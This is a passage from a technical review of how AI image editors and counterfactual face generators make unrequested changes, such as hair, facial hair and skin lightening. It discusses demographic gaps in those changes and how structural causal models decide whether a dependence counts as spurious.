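| Nano Banana | 17.0 | 21.7 | 9.7 | 24.2 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| Bagel-Edit | 24.1 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 28.4 | 20.6 | 15.7 |
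| Kontext-Pro | 23.5 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 25.9 | 20.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-Edit | 32.1 | 22.9 | 18.6 | 33.2 | 27.9 | 21.6 |
| Flux-Dev | 72.2 | 68.1 | 52.1 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 64.0 |

Without Flux-Dev, the average is much lower, about 17 on CelebA and 21 on CelebSET. Its makers optimized Flux-Dev for generating images rather than editing them, and the faces it produced barely resembled the people in the photographs.

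Hats and glasses mostly caused fewer unrequested changes than new hair, although Nano Banana was an exception on CelebSET. Part of this difference may arise because a beanie covers most of the hair, so Gemini, the tracker, can't detect changes underneath.

### The most common pairs

Nair and colleagues call a requested edit and an unrequested change a pattern if the change follows at least 15% of requests for that edit. They report which editors showed each pattern, but not how often it occurred. The table shows how many editors had each of the most common patterns in which a new category appeared. A dash means the pattern is not listed for that collection.

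| Request | Unrequested change | Editors on CelebA (of 5) | Editors on CelebSET (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutton chops | Handlebar mustache | 3 | 4 |
| Bob cut | Straight hair | 3 | 2 |
| Bob cut | Brown hair | 2 | 3 |
| Mutton chops | Pencil mustache | 2 | – |
| Straight hair | Brown hair | 2 | – |
| Curly hair | Brown hair | – | 2 |

The researchers attribute such pairs to spurious correlations from training: the editors straighten the hair because they have learned to associate bobs with straight hair. That is plausible, but the tracker could also have produced some of these pairs.

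To validate the tracker, four people labeled the eight features in 300 pictures that SeedEdit made from 12 photographs. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the majority on 79.65% of the 2,400 labels, compared with 70.31% for GPT-4o. Gemini did badly on hair type. In 96 cases people labeled the hair neither straight nor curly, for instance because it was slightly wavy. Gemini gave the same label in only two of these cases and usually labeled the hair straight or curly instead. If it labels wavy hair curly before a bob cut and straight afterward, the matrix records a change that people wouldn't see.

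Hair color has a similar problem because the list of nine colors includes neither blond nor gray. Gemini has to label blond hair as another color or none, so a slight change of shade could register as a change to brown.

Any inconsistency in Gemini's answers also counts as a change. If Gemini changed its answer for 2% of features when nothing in the picture had changed, then with seven unrequested features per instruction, this would add 14 false changes per 100 instructions, about Nano Banana's whole total on CelebA. The validation compared Gemini with people, so it doesn't show how consistent Gemini is with itself. Having it label two nearly identical copies of each photograph would help measure this.

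### Compared with what?

Even with a perfect tracker, a high number in the cell for bob cuts and brown hair could come from an editor that turns hair brown whatever the instruction. An unrelated request can serve as the placebo, which gives an excess for each cell:

excess(r→c) = N(r, c) / N(r) − N(u, c) / N(u)

N(r) is the number of times the experimenter requested r, N(r, c) is the number of times change c followed, and u is an unrelated request, such as one for glasses. Dividing by the number of requests matters because the 140 instructions include ten for beanies but only two for bob cuts.

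Suppose an editor gives a bob cut to 500 people who don't have brown hair, and the hair turns brown in 90 cases (18%), enough to count as a pattern. If adding only glasses to the same people turns their hair brown in 75 cases (15%), the excess for the bob cut is 3 percentage points. If adding glasses does so in five cases (1%), the excess is 17 points, and the bob cut clearly makes a difference.

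Nair and colleagues report no such comparison. They also had no condition in which the editor was meant to leave the whole picture unchanged. Four of their instructions, such as "Keep their circular glasses", come close, but they don't report those results separately. They have released their images, so other researchers could calculate the excess for each cell.

The pose sequences provide a rough baseline because the only requested edit is a turn of the head. Unless the researchers also counted heads that turned the wrong way, every unrequested change in these sequences was to hair, facial hair, a hat or glasses. Every editor made unrequested changes at more than half the rate it did in the hair sequences, and SeedEdit's two rates were nearly equal. Many of the unrequested changes in the hair sequences might therefore have happened without any request about hair. The comparison is imperfect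 because turning a head exposes different parts of the hair and forces the editor to redraw the face.

Telling an editor to change nothing gives a cleaner baseline. In *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this ten times in a row with four editors, using 120 pictures of creatures, buildings and scenery. They measured the change with LPIPS, which scores how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. For photographs, the average score after ten rounds was 0.36 to 0.43 with FLUX.2, depending on the subject, and 0.77 to 0.82 with Qwen Image 2.0. Editors can therefore alter a picture considerably without being asked to, although a single round would alter it less.

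An experimenter could run the same instruction once on every face and track the eight features. Ideally, they would also run an unrelated edit, because an image editor might copy the picture when the instruction is to change nothing but redraw the face for any other request.

### When one edit starts from another

Earlier edits in a sequence affect later ones, because each edit after the first starts from an altered picture. Nair and colleagues compared every edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity and found that the similarity fell at each step, with the largest drop at the first. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) describes the same accumulation, in which any drift in a person's identity becomes part of the input to the next edit.

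Nair and colleagues don't break the unrequested changes down by step, and the order of instructions was the same for every face, so some cells are hard to interpret. One of the two bob cuts is the first instruction in its sequence, while the other comes fourth, after requests for caramel brown, pin-straight and lavender hair. If the hair turns brown at the fourth step, the editor may have undone the lavender, so the change wouldn't show that it links bobs to brown hair.

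This may affect the mixed sequences most, which had the highest rates for all six editors on CelebSET. In one, the first three instructions add ebony hair, a panama hat and a mustache. The fourth is meant to change only the mustache, but the editor can also lose the hat or the hair color. Applying each instruction directly to the original photograph would avoid the problem, and randomizing the order of the instructions would make it measurable.

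### Men, dark-skinned men and old faces

Editors made more unrequested changes to men than to women. In CelebA's hair sequences, for example, Kontext-Pro made 25.5 unrequested changes per 100 instructions for men and 14.7 for women, and Nano Banana made 18.0 and 12.6. In CelebSET, dark-skinned men had the highest rates in almost every test. In the hair sequences, SeedEdit's rate per 100 instructions was 33.3 for dark-skinned men and 17.0 for light-skinned men, the next highest group.

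The gap between men and women may come partly from the choice of features. Two of the eight are the mustache and the beard. An editor can remove a man's stubble or turn it into a goatee, but most women have no facial hair to change. The matrix leaves out makeup and earrings, which might change more often in pictures of women. Comparing each group with its own do-nothing baseline would show how much of the gap depends on the request.

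The choice of features can't as easily explain the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned men. But the CelebSET photographs show only 16 dark-skinned men, so a few people whose hair or beards are hard to classify could have a large influence on that gap.

Old faces also had higher rates in most tests. In CelebA's hair sequences, the four editors other than Flux-Dev made about seven or eight more changes per 100 instructions for old people than for young ones. Gender may confound this difference, because old people in CelebA are more often men and the researchers don't compare old and young people of the same gender. The tracker may also be less consistent for old people because it has no category for gray hair.

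### Skin tone and race

In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) looked at attributes that the matrix leaves out. They chose 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups, and wrote 20 prompts that don't mention race, skin tone or gender. Half of the prompts ask for an occupation, such as a senior executive or a cleaner, and the other half concern disability, aging, poverty and similar situations. Three editors applied every prompt to every portrait, producing 5,040 pictures.

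Two vision-language models scored how each picture differed from the original. By their combined scores, the skin became lighter in 62% to 71% of the pictures, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. Race appeared to change, clearly or ambiguously, in 14% of the pictures of Indian people and 1% of those of White people. The most affected group was Indian people for FLUX.2-dev, Black people for Step1X-Edit and Southeast Asian people for Qwen-Edit.

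This study had no do-nothing baseline either. The prompts also specified new settings, and a bright office can make skin look lighter without any change to the person. That may help explain why even White people's skin often became lighter. It would explain the difference between groups only if brighter light affected the judges' scores more for dark skin, or if the lighting in the original portraits differed between groups. Each racial group has only 12 portraits, and the researchers deliberately didn't match them for lighting.

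Seo and colleagues then put a description of the person before the instruction, for example "deep brown skin with warm undertones". They report results for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed race the most. On a scale from 1 (same race) to 5 (complete change), the score fell by 1.48 for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

These reductions can't be averages over all the portraits. The seven groups are about equal in size, so the overall reduction would be 0.87, but the editor's average score started at 1.62 and can't fall below 1. The figures may cover only portraits whose race had visibly changed, in which case any second attempt, even without the descriptions, would probably have produced some of the improvement. The descriptions also lowered the editor's score for following the instruction by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and a weaker edit leaves more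 of the original face unchanged.

In a further experiment with sentences about occupations, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit produced the stereotypical gender for the job in 84% and 86% of cases. But most of these sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, such as "he" for the janitor and "she" for the nurse, so the editors may have been following the pronouns.

### Where models and people disagreed

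Thirty people also rated 500 of the pictures, and each picture got three ratings. On the skin tone scale, 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin.

| Editor | Skin tone, models | Skin tone, people | Edit success, models | Edit success, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 | 4.63 | 3.86 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 | 3.90 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 | 4.60 | 4.12 |

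People also saw the skin become lighter, but the change they reported was only a third to two fifths as large as in the models' ratings. They gave the edits lower ratings for success than the models did. Their ratings of race change were close to the models' (1.39 to 1.52 for people, 1.36 to 1.62 for models).

How Seo and colleagues combined the two models' scores explains part of the gap. When the scores differed by one point, they took the average and rounded it up, so a picture rated "no change" by one model and "slightly lighter" by the other counted as lighter, while one rated "no change" and "slightly darker" counted as unchanged. This inflates the 62–71% figure by an amount that depends on how often the models disagreed.

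The prompt also included each person's race, gender and age. If a model had learned to associate image editing with lightening dark skin, this information alone could lead it to report more lightening in pictures of Black people. The human ratings also differed significantly between racial groups, so the difference between groups is better supported than the overall rate.

### Reconstruction, drift or a learned link

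An unrequested change has at least three possible sources. The editor may reconstruct the photograph poorly, it may pull every face it redraws towards a common or popular type, or it may have learned to link the changed attribute with the requested one. Most current editors compress the picture into a smaller grid of numbers with an autoencoder, edit that grid, and expand it back into a picture, so an experimenter can also compress and expand the picture without editing it. The table shows where the change should appear if it has only one of these sources.

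| Source of the change | Compression only | Unrelated edit | Requested edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reconstruction | yes | yes | yes |
| General drift | no | yes | yes |
| Learned link | no | no | yes |

Compression can alter a face even when no edit is requested. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) tested neural networks that compress portraits into very small files and found that some of them changed the skin type of African faces. Human annotators confirmed part of the measured change, and the rest came from classifiers that made more mistakes on blurred pictures of some skin colors.

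In editors, compression seems to matter less than editing at first. When Wang and colleagues ran ten rounds of each without the other, editing caused most of the broad changes in color and tone, while compression mainly affected fine detail. Over long sequences, both matter. Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) developed a correction for each in *Déjà-VAE*. After fifty instructions to change nothing, pictures were almost as degraded with one correction as with neither, but using both kept them nearly intact.

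Poor reconstruction doesn't fit Seo and colleagues' results well, because a text description of the person reduced the change in skin tone, and the compression step doesn't use the text. General drift fits better, since skin became lighter across different kinds of prompts. Seo and colleagues decline to name a cause.

Such a drift could come from training on people's preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that people asked to rank pictures by quality favored attractive faces, even among real photographs. Models trained to predict such preferences showed the same bias, and using them to steer a generator made its faces younger and more feminine.

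Seo and colleagues' age scores also show a slight shift toward younger faces. FLUX.2-dev averaged 2.89, where 3 means no change, even though one of the 20 prompts asks for thirty years of aging. If that prompt always received the maximum score of 5, the other 19 would average 2.78.

A learned link is easiest to recognize when the change is specific and unusual. *TrueSkin* (2025) found such a link in FLUX.1-dev when it generated images from text alone. Mentioning braided hair tended to produce darker skin, even when the prompt asked for pale skin. Among the patterns Nair and colleagues reported, the best candidate is the handlebar mustache that editors add when asked for mutton chops. Poor reconstruction wouldn't add a handlebar mustache, and neither would a drift towards common faces, because few people wear one. The editors may have learned the pair from pictures of men who wore both, or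 they may confuse the names of rare styles of facial hair.

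## What must be assumed before a dependence can be called spurious?

An experiment can show that an image editor has learned to add a handlebar mustache whenever it draws mutton chops. Calling that link spurious requires the further assumption that growing mutton chops does not lead real men to grow the mustache too. Some assumptions of this kind are obvious, such as that glasses don't make people older. Others are open to argument, and the same measurement can then count as evidence of a fault or of correct behavior, depending on what is assumed.

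### Three explanations of the same photographs

At least three processes could have produced the invented population of 1,000 faces, in which 60% of the old and 20% of the young wear glasses. In the first, a coin toss decides each person's age, and then 60% of the old and 20% of the young get glasses. In the second, 40% of people get glasses, and then 75% of those with glasses and a third of the rest become old. In the third, each person draws a card that states both an age and whether to wear glasses, so neither attribute affects the other.

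All three processes give the same expected frequencies. They differ only when someone intervenes:

| Process | Share old after adding glasses to everyone | Share with glasses after making everyone old |
|---|---|---|
| Age affects glasses | 50% | 60% |
| Glasses affect age | 75% | 40% |
| The card decides both | 50% | 40% |

More photographs would not help to choose between them, and measuring a third attribute may not either. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give an example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* with three yes-or-no variables in a chain. A coin toss decides the first, and each of the others copies the one before it, with occasional random flips. A chain that runs in the opposite order can produce the same frequencies. If each copy has a 10% chance of being flipped and the first variable is switched on, the last is on in 82% of cases. If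 the chain runs the other way, the figure is 50%, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

We rule out the second process for glasses and age because we know how people come to wear glasses. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write more generally in *Causal Inference* that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

### A structural causal model of gray hair

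A structural causal model is a precise way to write such assumptions down. It has four parts:

- observed variables, such as age and hair color
- background variables, which stand for everything outside the model
- a function for each observed variable, which computes it from its causes and the background variables
- a probability distribution over the background variables

The causal graph has an arrow from each observed variable to every variable whose function uses it. An intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

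Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, work through an example with age, gender and gray hair. In their invented population, 40% of the old and 20% of the young have gray hair, and the old are more often men. Age affects hair color, while age and gender correlate without affecting each other. The function for gray hair is

H = U₁ if the person is old, and H = U₂ if the person is young

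where U₁ and U₂ are independent background variables that equal 1 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2. Each person therefore has two hidden traits: whether their hair would be gray in old age, and whether it would be gray in youth.

How would a young man without gray hair look if he were old? The model answers in three steps:

1. Abduction: work out what the picture reveals about the background variables. The man is young and his hair is not gray, so U₂ = 0. The picture reveals nothing about U₁, which still has a 40% chance of being 1.
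2. Action: replace the function for age with the constant "old".
3. Prediction: recompute everything else. His hair now equals U₁, so it is gray with a probability of 40%. He is still a man, because gender does not depend on age.

The answer depends on the function, which the photographs do not determine. Suppose that hair is gray if U₂ = 1, or if the person is old and U₁ = 1, and that U₁ now equals 1 with probability 0.25. The graph is the same, and the share of gray hair is still 20% among the young and 40% among the old (1 − 0.75 × 0.8), but the young man's chance of gray hair in old age is now 25%. In a third model, hair color depends on the hidden factor that decided the person's age instead of on age itself. This model also fits the photographs, but in it, making the man old never turns his hair gray.

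Pan and Bareinboim calculate that every model with their graph and these frequencies gives a probability between 25% and 50%. An editor that makes a face older and changes nothing else gives 0%, so leaving the hair unchanged can be just as wrong as changing it too much.

The range narrows to a single number if we also assume that aging never turns gray hair dark again. The first model violates this, because 12% of people in it (0.2 × 0.6) have hair that would be gray in youth but not in old age, which is biologically odd. Under the assumption, the 20-point increase in gray hair must come entirely from the 80% who were not gray when young, so exactly 25% of them would be gray in old age.

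The average effect is easier to determine. Making everyone old instead of young raises the share with gray hair by 20 percentage points in both models that have an arrow from age to hair. Kocaoglu and colleagues cite the general result that if two models have the same correct graph, no hidden common causes and the same observed frequencies, they give the same frequencies under every intervention. So a graph and a set of photographs can be enough to determine how often gray hair should appear when a generator ages a thousand faces, but not which of those faces should get it.

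### What photographs cannot teach a generator

Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers. The first concerns what we see (how common is gray hair among the old?), the second what happens when we act (how common would it be if everyone were old?), and the third what would have happened to a particular individual (would this man's hair be gray if he were old?). By their causal hierarchy theorem, information from a lower layer almost never settles all the questions in a higher one. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

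Even a perfect randomized trial leaves third-layer questions open. In one of their examples, half of all patients survive whether or not they get a drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial gives the same result either way, but a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case and would have survived without it in the second.

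Pan and Bareinboim extend the theorem to images. They prove that labeled photographs almost never determine how a picture should change after an intervention, even when the causal graph is known. One reason is that the function is unknown, as in the gray hair example. The other is that pictures contain attributes nobody labeled, such as smiling. Suppose that at every age, half of people smile. In one model, aging leaves a person's expression alone. In another, aging makes everyone who smiles stop and everyone else start. The second model is absurd, but it fits the same photographs and the same graph of age, gender and hair.

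These limits apply to what a generator can learn about people from photographs, not to tests of the generator itself. A generator could reproduce its training collection perfectly and still get every edit wrong, and making its pictures more realistic would not correct this. An experimenter, however, can run the generator twice from the same latent code, and so can answer all three kinds of question about it. In the smiling example, the average effect would be zero, but the flips would be visible in the pairs of pictures.

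Bareinboim and colleagues add that the theorem is no reason to give up on causal inference, since much of the field consists of finding assumptions that make such conclusions possible. Pan and Bareinboim rely on such assumptions. The user chooses which attributes matter and supplies a graph, and they train a generator whose internal connections follow that graph. They prove that if the generator also fits the photographs, its results for those attributes stay within the calculated range.

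They tested this on handwritten digits in two colors, some with a bar across the top. Higher digits were red more often and had a bar less often, but only the link between digit and bar was causal. When an editor turns a red 3 with a bar into a 6, the digit should therefore stay red, and the bar should disappear at least 66% of the time. Over four runs, their generator stayed within that range, and all three comparison methods fell outside it.

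The evidence on faces is thinner. In CelebA-HQ, 71% of the young faces are women and 66% of the old ones are men. The comparison methods sometimes changed a person's gender when making them older, while Pan and Bareinboim's generator kept the gender and made gray hair more likely. Pan and Bareinboim support this with example pictures but give no rates.

### Generators built around a graph

CausalGAN, the generator that produced women with mustaches, also has its causal graph built in. A small network generates each label using only random numbers and the labels that the graph lists as its causes.

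The experimenter sets the mustache label by overriding the mustache network's output. If the graph has an arrow from gender to mustache, the gender label is generated first, so the override doesn't affect it and the share of men stays at 42%. If the arrow ran from mustache to gender, the gender network would take the new label as input and produce almost only men, even with the same photographs and training method.

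Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that a wrong graph of this kind gives incorrect results for interventions but leaves the conditional distributions correct. A user who generated faces without intervening and selected those with mustaches would see only men under either graph, so would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Kocaoglu and colleagues' proof that the interventions work assumes that no hidden factor affects two labels at once, which is doubtful for a collection of celebrity photographs. It also assumes that every combination of labels has some chance of occurring. Women with mustaches never occur in the training data, so the proof does not cover the paper's most famous pictures. The researchers call it surprising that these pictures came out so well.

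CausalGAN makes new faces. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, wanted to alter a given one, and their system, ImageCFGen, follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. An encoder E estimates a latent code from the picture x and its labels a. The experimenter changes a label, and a separate model updates every label that depends on it. The generator G then draws the new face from the old code and the updated labels a_c:

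x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)

If the graph has an arrow from "young" to "gray hair", making someone old may also add the gray-hair label, with a probability learned from the training labels. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that a correct counterfactual requires both the true graph and the true functions. They assume the graph and restrict the functions to a family simple enough for the data to determine them.

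Separating the labels from the image generator lets an experimenter change the age label while keeping the gray-hair label off. Any graying that still appeared would have to come from the image generator, because the assumed arrow from age to gray hair would have been cut. A pretrained StyleGAN2 has no labels that can be set this way. The test is needed even when the graph over the labels is correct, because the image generator can still learn from its training photographs that an "old" label goes with glasses.

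### Asking for blond hair

Many generators accept labels but have no graph. In *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when such a generator learns from photographs in which the label correlates with something else. They trained BigGAN, a GAN that takes a label as input, on CelebA with "blond" as the label, and used a classifier to count three groups that are uncommon among blond people. Because the classifier makes mistakes, the table also gives the classifier's results on the real photographs.

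| Among blond faces | Labels of the photographs | Classifier, photographs | Classifier, BigGAN | Classifier, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.72% | 5.85% | 3.97% | 6.13% |
| People with glasses | 1.66% | 1.85% | 0.88% | 1.90% |
| People without lipstick | 18.78% | 17.61% | 11.04% | 16.34% |

The generator exaggerated all three imbalances. Nam and colleagues call this problem spurious causality and argue that it is worse than an ordinary correlation because the user sets the label. Switching the label to "blond" while holding the random numbers fixed is an intervention on the generator, and it causes more of the faces to be female. A user might conclude that hair color and gender are causally related in people as well.

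The first stage of their correction uses a separately trained classifier for blond hair, which does worse on blond men. An error that is only at the 20th percentile among generated blond men is at about the 70th percentile among all generated blond people. During training, the researchers therefore give the generator a small reward for blond faces that this classifier fails to recognize, which produces more men without anyone labeling gender. In the second stage, they discard some of the finished pictures so that the rest match the photographs more closely.

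The corrected share of men, 6.13%, is close to the share in photographs of blond people, but this match does not remove the dependence. If the label changed only hair color, about 42% of the blond faces should be men, as in CelebA as a whole. A 6% share suits someone who wants pictures of typical blond celebrities, but not someone who wants the same people with blond hair.

Nam and colleagues also tried to produce equal numbers of blond men and women, using 4,000 faces with gender labels. The classifier labeled 47.11% of the output male, nearly the same as the 47.15% it labels male in a set that is actually half male. This balances the output, but partly by discarding pictures of women. The result doesn't show that a particular man stays a man when the user switches his label to "blond".

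### How researchers score these models

Nobody has a photograph of what a person would have looked like with a different attribute, so researchers score models on properties that any correct counterfactual should have. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, used three such properties, along with a general measure of how realistic the pictures look:

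- Composition: if the experimenter changes nothing, the picture should stay the same. This is the do-nothing baseline that the large tests of image editors lacked.
- Effectiveness: classifiers should find the attributes that the model was supposed to produce.
- Minimality: the new picture should differ from the old one enough to show the change, but by less than a typical picture of another person who has the new attribute.

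A fourth property, reversibility, requires that changing an attribute and then changing it back restores the original. Melistas and colleagues left it out because some interventions cannot be undone.

The experiments compared three kinds of generator on 64-by-64-pixel CelebA pictures: a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a hierarchical VAE. A VAE compresses a picture into a code and reconstructs the picture from it, and a hierarchical VAE uses several layers of codes. One graph contained only smiling and glasses, with no arrow between them. A more complex graph connected age, gender, beards and baldness.

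The hierarchical VAE preserved images best when no attribute was changed. With the smaller graph, reconstructing a face once produced an LPIPS difference of 0.06, compared with about 0.29 for the VAE and the GAN. After ten rounds, the differences were 0.20 for the hierarchical VAE, 0.42 for the VAE and 0.46 for the GAN. The hierarchical VAE also had the best effectiveness in most tests, but the results for the complex graph were uneven. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of an attribute's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

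| Attribute changed | Attribute checked | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Gender | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Age | Age | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Beard | Beard | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Baldness | Baldness | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Gender | Beard | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Age | Baldness | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Gender was easy to change, but attempts to add or remove beards mostly failed. After a change of age, the baldness in the pictures bore almost no relation to the baldness specified by the model. Melistas and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of bald people in the training data. A poor classifier is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the hierarchical VAE scored 0.86 for baldness with the same classifier after a change of gender.

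No generator was best throughout on the other two measures. With the complex graph, the GAN's pictures were the most realistic, although they often lost the person's identity and background. The ordinary VAE made the smallest unnecessary changes with that graph, by a slight margin. The hierarchical VAE also failed when the researchers increased the resolution to 256 by 256 pixels, which is still far below StyleGAN2's.

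The effectiveness score assumes that the graph is correct. After a change of age, for example, the classifiers check whether baldness matches the value that the assumed graph and its learned functions produced. A model with an arrow from glasses to age could therefore get a perfect score for making people older whenever it added glasses. The benchmark measures how well a generator follows its graph, so the graph itself needs separate justification.

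### What a smile took away

Diffusion models make sharper pictures than VAEs, but they have no compact code that describes the person. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori et al., 2025) adds one. During abduction, the model runs the denoising steps backward to turn the photograph into noise that preserves its layout, and an encoder summarizes higher-level features, such as the structure of the face, in a second code. The model keeps both while the labels change.

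For CelebA-HQ, their graph contained smiling, an open mouth and glasses, with an arrow from smiling to the open mouth. In early experiments, changing the smile sometimes also removed a person's hair or glasses. Rasal and colleagues attributed this to spurious correlations and addressed it by giving the model four more labels: "Male", "Wearing Lipstick", "Bald" and "Wearing Hat". They never changed these labels, which were there to supply information that the model might otherwise infer from the smile. If smiling people in the photographs are more often women, for instance, a model given only the smile label can use it as a clue to gender, and hence to hair. Supplying gender separately makes this less likely.

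This is the same problem as with the unlisted earrings, except that this generator has an explicit graph. The first graph left out hair, so it did not prevent hair from changing. Rasal and colleagues found the missing attributes by looking at pictures, and they don't report how often the hair loss occurred before or after the fix.

They also set one of the effects by hand, opening the mouth whenever they switched a smile on and closing it whenever they switched the smile off. An open mouth in their smiling faces is therefore no evidence that the generator links smiling to an open mouth.

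The second code helped keep the person recognizable. When the researchers added or removed glasses at a moderate guidance strength (how strongly the labels steer the picture), the LPIPS change fell from 0.171 with the layout noise alone to 0.096 with both codes. The F1 score for glasses fell slightly, from 99.1% to 96.9%. Stronger guidance usually made the requested attribute more reliable and the person less recognizable. An experimenter who measures unintended changes in such a model should report the guidance strength, because a link between two attributes might appear only at some settings.

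Rasal and colleagues concede that their training does not determine the second code uniquely. Two versions of the model could fit the photographs equally well and still return different faces for the same request. Pan and Bareinboim's theorem describes this situation.

### When the cause is a convention

The researchers chose all these graphs themselves, and for some attributes the choice is hard to defend. Nam and colleagues treat lipstick and gender as a spurious pair, correlated but not causally related. Their unsupervised correction hardly changed the correlation. The share of men among generated faces with lipstick rose from 0.28% to 0.33%, while the classifier found 0.80% in the photographs. It is odd to say that gender has no influence on who wears lipstick. In most places where celebrities are photographed, women wear it far more often because custom encourages them to and discourages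 men. That custom is part of how gender affects lipstick use, just as failing eyesight is part of how age affects the wearing of glasses.

Unlike eyesight, conventions vary between places and can change within a generation, so an arrow from gender to hair length may be right for one collection of photographs and wrong for another. People may also accept that a convention exists and still not want a generator to follow it. That preference is reasonable, but it is a different objection from calling the link spurious, and it requires different evidence.

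Whether longer hair is an unintended change depends on what changing someone's gender in a portrait is supposed to mean. If it means altering the shape of the face, there is no reason for the hair to grow. If it means showing how the same person might look after growing up as a woman, longer hair is a sensible guess wherever most women wear their hair long.

An experimenter can separate the two with what Bareinboim and colleagues call nested counterfactuals, in which one attribute takes the value it would have had under a different setting of another. One example is how old a man would look as a woman if he kept the hair he has as a man. The difference between that age and how old he would look as a woman with a woman's usual hair is the part of gender's effect on apparent age that passes through hair. Estimating it requires a graph with an arrow from gender to hair, so the experimenter still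 has to take a position on the convention.

It can also be unclear whether an attribute describes the person or the picture. Lipstick does not change anyone's gender, but it can change which gender a viewer sees, and the people who labeled CelebA were viewers. Similarly, CAGE's finding that baldness causes age is wrong if age means how long someone has lived, but quite plausible if it means how old they look, since a man who shaves his head may well look older right away. Apparent age fits the experiment better, because CAGE measured age with a classifier trained on labels that people had assigned by looking at photographs.

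The table gives both readings for four links that tests of generators have found or looked for.

| Link in the generator | Spurious if | Not spurious if |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hair makes a face older | age means years lived | age means how old the person looks |
| Adding lipstick makes a face female | gender belongs to the person | gender is what viewers see |
| Making a face female lengthens the hair | only the face should change | the picture should follow local custom |
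| Adding glasses wrinkles the skin | age means either of these | – |

When Kabra and Balakrishnan edited faces to add glasses, the faces also gained wrinkles. Calling that dependence spurious requires assuming only that glasses do not wrinkle the skin, which nobody would contest, however they define age. A rise in apparent age is harder to classify, because glasses may make somebody look older, and a generator that raised the age score for that reason would accurately reflect how people see faces. Experimenters who want a firm example of a spurious dependence would do better to measure wrinkles than apparent age.
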